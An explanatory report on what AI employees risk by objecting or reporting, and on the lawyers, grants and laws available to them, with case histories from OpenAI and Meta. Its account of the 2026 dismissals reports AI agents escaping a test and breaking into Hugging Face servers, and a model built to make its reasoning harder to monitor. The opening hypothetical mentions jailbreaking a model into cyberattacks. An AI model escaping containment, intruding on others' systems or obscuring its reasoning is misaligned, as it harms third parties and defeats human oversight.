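# Outside legal and financial support for AI employees who object or report

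## What objecting or reporting can cost an AI employee

People who work at companies developing advanced AI often learn of a danger before outsiders do, because they run the safety tests, read the results and see what managers do with them. Some have warned regulators, legislators or the press, and a handful of outside organizations now offer such people free lawyers, grants and other practical help. How much help someone needs depends first on what they decide to do.

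Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, illustrate the decision with a hypothetical case. A developer trains a model that beats its competitors' latest releases. A routine internal evaluation then shows that, after some jailbreaking (prompting that gets around its safeguards), the model will plan and carry out cyberattacks that could do tens of millions of dollars in damage. Under pressure to compete, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to defeat, and publicly misdescribes the test results. An employee who has seen the real results is an AI insider, meaning a current or former employee or contractor of an AI developer who knows things the public does not.

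### Objecting, disclosing and halting

Objecting inside the company, to a manager, a safety team or an internal reporting line, can be risky for an employee even though no confidential information leaves the company. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) covers the lawsuits of 897 US employees who had complained internally before suing their employers for defrauding the government. By the employees' own account, the company ignored 60% of the complaints, opened an investigation in 6% of cases, and fired the employee in 37%. Because all these cases ended up in court, the sample leaves out employers who listened, so the true odds for an internal complaint are surely better.

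Disclosure means passing information about a danger or wrongdoing to a regulator, legislator, journalist or other outsider. A statute may protect an employee who reports to a government agency but not one who gives the same document to a newspaper. Employees' confidentiality agreements also become relevant as soon as information leaves the company.

In a safety halt, an employee stops, or refuses to continue, training or deployment because of a safety concern. This immediately delays the company's work and costs it money, and a manager can treat it as simply refusing to do the job. Laws about disclosure may not cover a halt, since the employee need not reveal anything to anyone. One person may object in March, refuse to work on the release in April and call a regulator in May, and their legal position can be different each time.

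### At-will employment and the pull of unvested shares

Most employees in the United States work at will, which means their employer may dismiss them without notice for any reason the law does not forbid. Some laws forbid retaliation, meaning punishment for objecting or reporting, but retaliation is hard to prove. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and cited sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and her former colleagues may not be able to either.

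Salary may be the smaller part of what staff at a leading developer stand to lose. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that most OpenAI staff work at will and could lose lucrative future payouts if dismissed. Much of that money comes as equity. Vested equity is shares an employee already owns, while unvested equity is shares the company has promised if the employee stays, typically in installments over several years.

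Suppose a researcher joins with a grant worth $2 million that vests evenly over four years, and the share price triples in the first year. By the end of that year, a quarter of the grant has vested and is worth $1.5 million. The researcher would lose the other $4.5 million by leaving. A rival developer might match the salary within weeks, but to match the unvested shares it would have to grant $4.5 million of its own stock at today's price, probably on a new vesting schedule. Even if nobody makes a threat, unvested equity therefore gives employees a stronger reason to stay than pay does, and that reason grows stronger as the company succeeds.

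Even vested shares can be at risk, although they already belong to the employee. In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had been pressing departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a contract not to criticize the company, or lose their vested equity. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo had nearly $2 million at stake. OpenAI apologized and promised not to enforce the terms. Bullock and Arnold point out that this promise did not change the law, and that another developer could propose a similar contract.

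Even undisputed shares may be hard to turn into cash. If a developer's stock does not trade on an exchange, holders can generally sell only when the company permits it, often in a sale whose dates and terms the company sets. A former employee with shares worth over a million dollars can therefore still have trouble paying a lawyer.

### Legal fees

The figure an AI insider is most likely to see comes from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI). Karl Koch, who co-wrote the article on Congress above, founded the group, which campaigns for AI developers to publish their internal whistleblowing policies. Koch told Transformer that one developer, which he would not name, had responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. AIWI also keeps a directory of lawyers and support groups, and its guide *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants* lists three organizations that can pay some of an insider's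 costs.

According to that guide, legal fees in retaliation cases commonly run from $20,000 to $200,000. The guide cites a short Fedweek news item, *Financial, Health and Other Costs of Whistleblowing Cited, Even When Settling*, in which one person reported the $20,000 figure and the loss of a home. The $200,000 figure does not appear in the item.

Fedweek was summarizing a survey by the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of the US Congress. The 21 respondents were whistleblowers at the Department of Veterans Affairs who had settled retaliation complaints. One other respondent gave a figure of $40,000, and another said litigation had cost three times the damages. Nine of the 21 waited between two and six years for a settlement.

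The lower end of AIWI's range rests on a federal employee's recollection, and the upper end has no visible source. The people surveyed are also a poor match for AI researchers. They worked for a government department and had agencies set up to handle retaliation complaints, while an AI insider would face a private company with a very large legal budget. They were also comparatively lucky. Of the 3,001 retaliation cases from the department that the Office of Special Counsel closed in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, only 196, or 6.5%, ended with any action in the employee's favor. The range may still be about right as a working estimate from people who deal with such cases, but it is not a measurement, and a long case could well cost more.

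AIWI notes that an insider who stays anonymous, or whose employer does not retaliate, may never have a legal bill.

### When the company makes a claim of its own

An AI employee who objects or reports may have to pay legal fees, and the company can also demand damages. Psst, a nonprofit that supports technology workers who raise concerns, has the headline "Tech whistleblowers face million-dollar debts, job loss and isolation" on its website. The headline probably refers to Naomi Nix's December 2025 article in *The Washington Post*, *She blew the whistle at Meta. Then her career fell apart*, and to the debts of Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook (now Meta).

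Wynn-Williams published a memoir about Meta in 2025. Meta went to arbitration, in which a private tribunal takes the place of a court, and won an order barring her from promoting the book or disparaging the company. Her lawyer told Nix that Meta was seeking "at least tens of millions of dollars". A British politician told Parliament that each breach of the order carried a $50,000 penalty and that Wynn-Williams was close to bankruptcy. Doctorow (2026), a commentator firmly on her side, puts the demand at $111 million in *Zuckerberg's increasingly bizarre war on whistleblowers*.

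Meta's spokesman told Nix that Wynn-Williams had not yet had to pay anything, so "debt" is too strong a word so far. At a hearing in August 2026, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*, Meta argued that she had agreed to arbitration when she accepted a $780,000 payout. If Doctorow's figure is right, the company is asking for about 140 times that payout. The threat has effects even if Meta never collects. Wilkins (2026), in *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets*, quotes a recent essay in which Wynn-Williams describes rehearsing sentences for fear of the next legal letter. Her case concerns a social media company and a book, but AI developers have used similar contract terms.

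### Lost pay and lower later earnings

AIWI also says that whistleblowers who suffer retaliation earn 7 to 10% less a year. The guide links to *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, which summarizes a study by Dey and colleagues and gives an estimate of 7.3 to 8.6%. Unlike the range for fees, this figure comes from research, though it measures something narrower than it appears to.

Dey and colleagues studied whistleblowers who sued between 1994 and 2012 under the False Claims Act, a US law that lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the government and keep a share of the money recovered. They found 89 whistleblowers who had worked at public companies on a professional networking site, and matched 86 of them with a colleague at the same firm who was of similar age, had a similar job and had not sued. They then compared how the two groups fared one, five and ten years after the filing.

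The study had no data on individual pay, so it used the median income of the neighborhood where each person lived, which averaged about $75,000 before the lawsuit. A drop of 8.6% therefore means that whistleblowers moved to areas where the typical income was about $6,500 lower. Someone who lost half their salary but stayed in the same house would show no personal loss. The study acknowledges that the measure is imprecise, and it probably misses most of what happens to highly paid people. It also excludes unvested shares. Kokotajlo put at risk about 300 times that yearly difference of $6,500.

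The study's career data are more useful for an AI insider. The average gap between jobs was 1.1 years, and 1.4 years for rank-and-file staff. The next job was as good or better for 52% and clearly worse for 10%, while 21% became self-employed and 35% changed industry. Dey and colleagues add that whistleblowers could expect a reward of about $140,000, which would more than make up for their losses. But that sum is the average settlement multiplied by the whistleblower's usual share and an 18.5% chance of settlement. Most of the lawsuits produced no settlement, and those who collected waited four years on average. The law also pays only for exposing fraud against the government, so a warning about a dangerous model would usually earn nothing.

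The people Nix interviewed had a harder time than these averages suggest. Yaël Eisenstat, who had run Facebook's election integrity work, took four years to find a comparable job. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta consultant, advertised for clients a year after going public and heard from no one; he lives on savings. Frances Haugen, who leaked Meta's internal research in 2021, has had many job offers, though she too had savings before she acted. Public disclosure about a famous company, in an industry with few large employers, probably damages a career more than a fraud suit that few people hear about.

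But AI skills are scarce, and developers differ in their attitudes toward employees who object or report. AIWI reports that William Saunders, who left OpenAI, signed a public letter on AI risk and testified in the Senate, now works at Anthropic. It also reports that Shane Jones still works at Microsoft, where he exposed safety problems in an image generator. The most likely loss for an AI researcher is about a year of pay plus any unvested equity. Applying "7 to 10%" to a researcher's salary would give a number with little meaning.

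### Health, security and relocation

The best-known evidence on health comes from *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello, 2010), a study of 26 people who had brought fraud cases against drug companies. Thirteen reported stress-related health problems and six a divorce or severe marital trouble, according to Bankhead (2010), and at least eight suffered "devastating" financial consequences such as foreclosure. These people had won their cases, and their median share of the money recovered was $3 million. The prevailing view among them was still that it had not been worth what they went through, although 22 of the 26 thought they had done something important.

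Dey and colleagues, by contrast, found no more divorces among whistleblowers than among their matched colleagues. Their result deserves more weight on divorce because Kesselheim and colleagues had no comparison group, and some marriages in any group of 26 will fail. It does not address the findings on stress, because public records do not show depression or anxiety.

The evidence on security and relocation is mostly anecdotal. Wynn-Williams's lawyers allege that Meta monitors her speech and associations. Several of the Veterans Affairs whistleblowers spoke of forced moves. Of the whistleblowers Dey and colleagues traced, 16% took their next job in another state, though some would have moved anyway. A foreign researcher who loses the job their visa depends on may have to leave the country.

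### Why the law leaves a gap

Many US whistleblower statutes protect people who report a violation of law, but an AI danger may not involve one. In Bullock and Arnold's invented case, a prosecutor might find a fitting charge after a disaster, but when the employee has to decide whether to report, the company's conduct is at most arguably illegal. If the employee reported the test results confidentially to a government agency and the company fired them for it, they would probably have no legal remedy. The law protects federal employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but private-sector workers have that kind of protection only in certain industries, such as railroads. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers some lawful dangers at AI developers, but only above a threshold that Sayidali and colleagues give as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1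 billion in damage. Cyberattacks costing tens of millions of dollars would fall well below that threshold.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would close much of this gap. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with colleagues from both parties. It would extend the "substantial and specific danger" standard to AI employees, void contracts that waive the right to report, and bar employers from forcing disputes over reporting into arbitration. It would protect reports within the company or to government officials, but not disclosures to the media.

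The Act was still a proposal on August 20, 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues published their article. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had offered nearly identical text, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. If the text does not become law, through that bill or another, before the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it lapses and its sponsors must start again. An AI insider weighing a disclosure in December 2026 should ask a lawyer whether federal protection exists yet before counting on it. Congress could also take protection away. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years, and some existing protection comes from state law.

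### Which help meets which cost

Given the state of the law, much depends on private help. AIWI's guide compares three organizations: LASST, which runs a legal defense fund (money set aside for legal costs) for AI safety whistleblowers; Psst; and The Signals Network, which has supported whistleblowers in several industries since 2017. All three give free legal advice, and Semafor's *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* reports that The Signals Network also provides housing. Each organization decides case by case, so an insider could ask for the help shown in the table but might not get it.

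| Cost | Outside help that could meet it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Legal fees | Free advice from all three organizations; grants for outside lawyers from LASST and The Signals Network, and to a limited extent from Psst | LASST handles only US legal matters |
| A company's claim for damages | Defense lawyers, and grants toward the costs of proceedings | None of the three lists payment of the damages themselves |
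| Lost pay | Grants for living expenses during proceedings, from Psst and The Signals Network | Long-term living costs |
| Lost unvested equity | None of the three lists it; a settlement might recover part, and a dedicated fund or an indemnity (a promise to make good the loss) could in principle cover it | Usually the whole sum |
| Vested shares the holder cannot sell | Legal advice on the share agreement before leaving; living-expense grants as a bridge | The wait for a permitted sale |
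| Lower later earnings | Career support from Psst and The Signals Network; a government reward where the report concerns a qualifying violation | Most of the loss when the danger was lawful |
| Health | Mental health support from Psst and The Signals Network | Costs that outlast the case |
| Security and relocation | Security grants from Psst and The Signals Network; temporary relocation in some cases | A permanent move |

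## Talking to an outside lawyer before acting

The help in that table is most useful to someone who has not acted yet, because a lawyer can still shape what they say and to whom. LASST, Psst and The Signals Network all take people before, during or after a disclosure, but afterwards a lawyer can mostly only defend what the employee has said. The employee in Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical case is still at the earlier stage, having seen the real test results but told nobody outside the company.

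### The first message

The employee should write from a device, account and network that the company does not control. Three AIWI pages, *LASST*, *Psst.org* and *The Signals Network Whistleblower Protection Fund (WPF)*, all rule out unencrypted email and work email, devices and networks. One reason is that an employer can read what passes through its own machines.

An employee who emails a lawyer from a work device or account may lose the legal confidentiality of those messages. In *Holmes v. Petrovich Development* (2011), a California appeals court held that an employee's emails to her lawyer were not confidential because she had written them from a company account on a company computer after the company warned staff that it might look at their messages. A year earlier, New Jersey's highest court had protected an employee who used a personal webmail account on a work laptop, so the answer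 varies with the state and the setup. A personal phone with the company's management software is probably closer to the California case.

Beyond that, the three organizations ask for different things.

| Organization | How to write | What to include | What to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASST | Email, from a ProtonMail account created for the purpose | A very high-level description, a way to reply, times for a first call | Anything that might breach a duty of confidentiality to an employer; anything that may be classified; anything that may be illegal to possess or share |
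| Psst | Its encrypted online Safe, ticking the box for an immediate consultation; the messaging app Signal if urgent | Details of the concern, the support wanted, a Signal number or Proton address | Documents and other attachments; classified information |
| The Signals Network | Email, preferably from ProtonMail, or Signal | A short timeline, the help needed, the goal | Documents and other attachments |

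AIWI mostly gives these instructions without the reasons. One reason to keep the description short is that lawyers' professional rules protect prospective clients, meaning people who are discussing with a lawyer whether to hire them, and a stranger who emails a lawyer a long story unprompted may not count as one. An organization that invites messages from whistleblowers probably does owe them confidentiality from the start, but it is safer not to rely on that by sending a page of evaluation results. The lawyer may also turn out to represent someone on the other side, in which case it is better if they have read as little as possible.

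Copying company documents may breach the employment contract, and a file can carry hidden marks that identify whoever downloaded it. Several AI developers now do defense work, and sending classified material to a lawyer without clearance can be a crime.

ProtonMail uses end-to-end encryption for messages between two ProtonMail accounts, but it doesn't encrypt the subject line, which should therefore reveal nothing sensitive. The Signals Network's timeline helps a lawyer spot legal deadlines. But the exact date of a meeting that only four people attended can identify the writer, and "this spring" is enough for a first message.

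LASST's rules are the strictest of the three. An employee could follow them with all three organizations, which would add one more exchange of messages. LASST also asks anyone who already has a lawyer to let that lawyer make contact. According to AIWI, The Signals Network wants applicants to have a lawyer only when they formally apply for support, so an employee without one can still make the first call to the network.

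### From the conflict check to a decision

Before hearing the employee's story, the lawyer checks for conflicts of interest. They ask for the names of the employer and the main people involved, and compare these with their past and present clients. A lawyer who already acts for the developer, or for a manager the employee might accuse, normally cannot take the case. AI developers and their investors hire many of the large law firms, so a famous firm may turn the employee away at this stage. If the employee withholds their own name, the lawyer can look up the employer but not the employee, and may have to run the check again later.

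The lawyer usually starts by reviewing papers the employee already holds lawfully: the offer letter, the confidentiality agreement, the share agreement and anything the company has asked them to sign on leaving. The lawyer then asks what the employee saw first-hand, who else knows, and whether the employee has already told anyone.

With those answers, the lawyer can consider each possible recipient. In the hypothetical case, SB 53 might protect a report to the California attorney general, but only if the employee's job includes assessing or managing the most serious safety risks and the danger is large enough. The lawyer also checks for deadlines, which can be short. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an employee of a listed company who suffers retaliation for reporting fraud against shareholders has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department.

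The employee then decides whether to report, wait or drop the matter. If they report, the lawyer can often deliver the information without naming them. Waiting may make sense if shares vest next month or if a bill that would protect the employee is close to passing, but the company may release the model in the meantime. An employee who drops the matter doesn't have to explain why to anyone, and the lawyer must keep the conversation secret.

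That duty of secrecy has an exception that could well matter in AI cases. The American Bar Association's model rules let a lawyer reveal a client's information to prevent "reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm", even if the client has decided to stay silent. California's version applies only where the lawyer expects a criminal act to cause the harm, so it would probably not cover a lawful but dangerous AI release. An employee should ask which state's rules the lawyer follows before describing a possible catastrophe.

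### What attorney-client privilege protects

Attorney-client privilege keeps confidential communications between client and lawyer for legal advice out of evidence. It begins when a person speaks to a lawyer in confidence to get legal advice, even if they haven't signed a contract or paid a fee, and it generally holds even if the lawyer turns the case down. Psst describes first consultations with its legal team as privileged, according to AIWI, and LASST's lawyers also offer privileged advice. For The Signals Network, AIWI says only that people can contact its lawyers directly. An employee who calls any of the three can reasonably begin by asking, "Are you a lawyer, and is this call privileged?" A court would decide any dispute over privilege, regardless of what an organization claims on its website.

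Lawyer-client privilege covers the client, the lawyer and the people the lawyer needs in order to give the advice, such as a paralegal or an interpreter. It does not cover a spouse, a sympathetic colleague or a journalist, and having one of them on a call with the lawyer can destroy the privilege for the whole conversation. Support organizations employ caseworkers, psychologists and communications staff as well as lawyers. A conversation with these non-lawyers may be confidential under the organization's policy but not privileged, unless it is part of the legal work. Colleagues who hire one lawyer together have privilege against outsiders, but generally not against each other in a later dispute between them.

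Employees are most likely to misunderstand the role of the company's own lawyers. These lawyers may be friendly, and their conversations with staff may be privileged, but the privilege belongs to the company. Its managers can read what an employee said and choose to disclose it to a regulator or a court.

Even with the right lawyer, the privilege protects the conversation, not the facts discussed in it. Suppose the employee tells a lawyer that a test on March 3 showed the model carrying out a cyberattack. If the case reaches court, the company cannot ask, "What did you tell your lawyer about March 3?" But it can ask, "What happened on March 3?" and "Did you copy the results?", and the employee must answer truthfully. Giving an internal report to a lawyer does not make the report privileged either.

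Attorney-client privilege also does not cover a request for help with a future crime or fraud. An employee may safely ask whether copying safety logs would be illegal. But if the employee asks for help stealing the model, and then steals it, a court can order the lawyer to testify.

Privilege limits what a court can force the client and lawyer to reveal, while anonymity keeps the employee's name from the recipient and anyone the recipient might tell. An employee can have privilege without anonymity, since a client's identity is usually not privileged, or anonymity without privilege, for example by sending an unsigned tip to a reporter. Psst and The Signals Network both allow an anonymous first consultation, which can give the employee both for a while, but anonymity is hard to maintain because the lawyer eventually needs a name for the conflict check, the share agreement or a court filing.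 Even with both protections, an employer could still identify the employee if, for example, only five people had seen the test results.

### Telling a lawyer a trade secret

Attorney-client privilege keeps the conversation out of evidence, but the employee may still not have been allowed to share the information with a lawyer. AI developers treat their model designs, training methods and many test results as trade secrets, and employees promise in writing not to reveal them. A federal statute, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), gives employees some protection when they disclose trade secrets to a lawyer.

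Congress passed the provision in 2016. It makes people immune from criminal and civil liability under federal and state trade-secret law if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to an attorney or a government official "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". It also covers trade secrets in court filings made under seal, and lets an employee who sues over retaliation for reporting a suspected violation share the secret with their lawyer. Contractors have the same immunity as employees. Employers must mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements signed since 2016. An employer that leaves it out cannot collect punitive damages or legal fees from that employee under the federal trade-secret act. Many AI insiders therefore have a version of the text in their contracts.

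The immunity has limits that are easy to miss. It applies to trade-secret law, and its text does not bar a claim for breach of contract, although a court would probably be reluctant to punish someone for asking a lawyer whether their employer had broken the law. It does not excuse breaking into a system to get the information. It also may not end a lawsuit quickly. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken documents and given them to his lawyer. The employee invoked the immunity, but the federal court let the case continue because it did not yet know what he had taken or whether he planned to use the documents for anything else.

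The hardest requirement for an AI insider to meet is a "suspected violation of law", but a suspicion is enough, even if it turns out to be wrong. In Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical case, the company has publicly misdescribed its test results. SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, and a misleading statement to investors could be securities fraud. The employee may doubt that either law applies to attacks on this scale but still honestly suspect that one does, and would then have a good claim to immunity for taking the question to a lawyer.

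If the company instead publishes the results accurately, admits that its safeguards are weak, and releases the model anyway, the employee may still think this is reckless. But if they know of no law against it and suspect no violation, the statute's wording does not cover them. One could argue that finding out whether conduct is illegal counts as investigating it, and a sympathetic judge might agree, but it would be unwise to rely on that argument when sharing the architecture of an unreleased model with a lawyer.

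This employee can still talk to a lawyer, because privilege does not depend on the employer having done anything illegal. They can say that their employer is about to release a model they believe could help people commit serious cyberattacks, that the company has broken no law they know of, and that they want to know what their contract allows. They can say all this without revealing a trade secret. The lawyer can read the contract, identify what information is already public, and advise on objecting internally or refusing to work on the release. If the lawyer then spots a possible violation, the employee can go into the details with much better protection. For an employee like this, the first conversation should therefore start in general terms and become specific only when the lawyer asks for details. Following LASST's instructions leads to the same kind of conversation.

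### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired three safety researchers in the fall of 2026 in a dispute over whom they had talked to outside the company. The dispute followed a security breach. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI revealed in July that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate independently.

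Tomek Korbak was the technical point of contact for METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Mikita Balesni also worked on OpenAI's investigation and that Jasmine Wang was a program manager on its safety team. On September 1, *The Information* published an article about Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design is said to improve performance while making its reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI reportedly treated the article as a possible leak and looked for its source.

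Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), relaying *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that in September the security team at OpenAI summoned the researchers, had them asked to open their own phones, and then wanted to see their Signal chats. The team suspected them of passing details of model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, an independent AI safety group. It reportedly found that the researchers had set their chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. Many people use that setting for ordinary privacy, and having it on does not show what anyone wrote.

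The *Journal* reported the dismissals on October 1. OpenAI said at the time that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On October 8 they sent a four-page reply to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, denying that they had leaked concerns about Astra to *The Information* or acted improperly in their dealings with METR. According to the letter, Balesni had worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI reasoning open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or restricting outside auditors.

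They also described the reasons OpenAI gave them. Korbak said the company told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. Wang said the reason she was given was her access to an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it, but the department never finished doing so. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary Koch wrote with two others who work on or support AI whistleblowing, adds that Wang opened the email by accident and reported it within minutes. It also reports that Balesni was told OpenAI no longer trusted him for "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".

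OpenAI defended the dismissals in an October 9 statement, saying that "[a] thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not connect the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. It also said publicly that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

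Korbak and OpenAI disagree about whether METR had anything to do with the firings. On the rest, both could be telling the truth as they see it. A researcher can remove what they consider sensitive from a document, share it in good faith, and still break a rule that required permission first. OpenAI has not said publicly what information it means, so outsiders cannot check. Koch argues that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then fired people for doing so. That criticism is fair if the real reason was sharing information with METR, but much less fair if it was discussing model designs in private chats with Greenblatt.

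In a letter dated October 29, twenty House Democrats led by Representative Greg Casar of Texas sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions, with answers due by November 13 (Constantin, 2026, *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*). They asked what the three fired researchers had shared, with whom, and why it was a fireable offense. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and they asked its chief executive, Sam Altman, to promise not to fire staff who share safety information.

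Casar had written before. On September 2, the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) had called OpenAI's answer to earlier questions about the Hugging Face breach "insufficient". According to the October letter, that answer also did not mention that two employees had warned executives months before the breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing.

No reply to the October letter and no lawsuit by the three seem to have become public. A letter from members of Congress has no legal force of its own. The signatories were in the minority in October and could not issue subpoenas, though their party takes control of the House in January 2027. Nothing public so far shows whether any of the three had a lawyer before the September meetings or has had outside funding since.

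The reported phone checks matter for anyone who has followed the advice to use a personal device. California's Labor Code generally forbids employers from asking for an employee's private messages, but makes an exception for messages the employer reasonably believes are relevant to an investigation of misconduct. OpenAI would presumably rely on that exception if California law applied. An employee asked to unlock their phone can say that it holds messages with a lawyer, and ask to speak to that lawyer first. The company may dismiss them for refusing, but if they hand over the phone voluntarily, they could lose attorney-client privilege over those messages and still be dismissed.

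The use of disappearing messages is also worth discussing with a lawyer. Once someone expects a lawsuit, they generally have a duty to keep relevant evidence, and self-deleting messages can look like concealment even if their content was innocent.

### An evaluator is not a lawyer

Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and the reporting that OpenAI had made him its contact supports him. But an employee in that position speaks to the evaluator on the company's behalf and within limits the company sets. The evaluator may care a great deal about the employee's concern, but its agreement is with the company, and it has no duty to protect the employee or keep a secret from the company. If the company later decides that a message to the evaluator exceeded those limits, the employee cannot withhold it as privileged.

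Talking to an independent researcher such as Greenblatt is riskier still, because the employee may not have the company's permission and the conversation is not privileged. Friendship, shared expertise and an encrypted app do not change this. The trade-secret immunity would not apply, because it covers only disclosures to attorneys and government officials and in sealed court filings. SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people within the company. If Congress passed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, it would not clearly protect disclosures to outside researchers.

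An evaluator such as METR can judge whether a test result is alarming, which most employment lawyers can't do. An employee who wants an expert's opinion before deciding can ask a lawyer to hire the expert. Privilege can then extend to the expert's work, provided the lawyer needs it to give legal advice. AIWI says LASST's grants can pay for technical consultants in such cases. The trade-secret immunity mentions attorneys but not their consultants, so the lawyer should settle what the expert may see before anyone sends the expert anything.

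## Free lawyers for former OpenAI employees in 2024

The best-known lawyer to represent AI insiders for free so far is Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor. In May 2024 he offered to represent a researcher who had just left OpenAI, and within about a month he had 15 clients. OpenAI had already dropped the contract terms that worried them most by then, so the timing matters in judging what his free help achieved.

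### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked people who left to promise never to criticize the company and never to reveal that they had made such a promise. The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in two Vox articles, which Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* excerpts. In two cases Piper reviewed, the papers expired after seven days. A departing employee would have struggled to find a lawyer and get considered advice in that time.

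In *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a lawyer used press reports to piece together OpenAI's exit terms. According to the post, new hires agreed that when they left they would sign a "general release" or lose even their vested profit participation units, OpenAI's form of equity. Signing a general release normally means giving up the right to sue over anything that happened during the job. Employees learned only when they were leaving that OpenAI's version also required lifelong silence.

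The lawyer thought the promise of silence was unenforceable. In contract law, a person who accepts a new obligation must get something new in return. An at-will employer can usually offer continued employment, but not to someone who is leaving. Departing employees already own their vested units, so letting them keep the units gives them nothing new.

The argument might fail if the original contract defined "general release" unusually broadly, or if OpenAI added a small benefit at the end, such as its own promise not to disparage the employee. The lawyer had not seen the contracts and was not licensed in California, and urged people to consult a lawyer who was.

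### Kokotajlo's refusal and OpenAI's reversal

Daniel Kokotajlo spent two years at OpenAI, working mainly on forecasting and governance, and resigned in April 2024. *OpenAI #8*, a blog post by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reprints his later statement about leaving. It was clear to Kokotajlo from the paperwork and his exchanges with OpenAI that he would lose his vested equity in 60 days unless he signed. He and his wife decided that his freedom to speak was worth more. He told OpenAI he thought the policy was unethical, and the company accepted his refusal.

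On May 11, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote on LessWrong, a site many AI safety researchers read, that the equity he had given up made up about 85% of his family's net worth. He found the equity hard to value, but news outlets later put it at $1.7 million to $2 million, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*.

Piper's first article appeared on May 17, and OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He apologized for the clause and said he had not known about it. On May 22 Vox published leaked documents that, according to Gizmodo, showed Altman and other executives had signed papers containing the equity terms.

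On May 23, OpenAI told its former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed an exit agreement, according to Bloomberg News' *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). OpenAI also released them from their promises not to disparage the company, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", and said it would drop the provision from future exit agreements.

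So Kokotajlo kept his shares, as he confirmed that same month. Some accounts still say he forfeited them, which is what he believed he was doing in April. In 2025, an interviewer from 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, more accurately described him as "risking giving up" millions. When he took that risk, he had no promise that the company would change its mind.

OpenAI's release did not cover people whose agreements were mutual. A mutual promise was the extra benefit that the lawyer on the forum thought could make a promise of silence enforceable, so the people OpenAI did not release may have had the weakest legal position and the most need of a lawyer. It is also unclear how many people the release reached. AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed the agreements, while only five have said publicly that OpenAI released them. Many of the others may have had no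 reason to announce it.

The reversal also covered only vested equity. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the team studying how to control very capable AI, says OpenAI fired him shortly before his first shares, worth close to $1 million, were due to vest. According to thezvi's summary of his account, he had shared a memo about weak security with the board, and OpenAI's official reason for firing him was that he had leaked information by sending a document to outside researchers. He says he had removed the confidential details first. OpenAI has said that raising security concerns did not lead to his dismissal.

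Aschenbrenner says the company offered him the equity if he signed the exit papers, and that he refused. The contract-law objection would not have helped him much, because he did not yet own the shares and OpenAI was therefore offering something new in exchange for his silence. An employer that has given up any claim to vested equity can still make such an offer, and it is harder to refuse the closer an employee is to a vesting date.

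### The "Right to Warn" letter

On June 4, 2024, thirteen people published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI, and two of Google DeepMind. Seven signed by name, while the four current OpenAI employees and two former ones signed anonymously.

They asked AI companies to commit to four things:

1. Make or enforce no agreement that bars criticism over risks, and do not punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
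2. Provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization.
3. Let current and former staff raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
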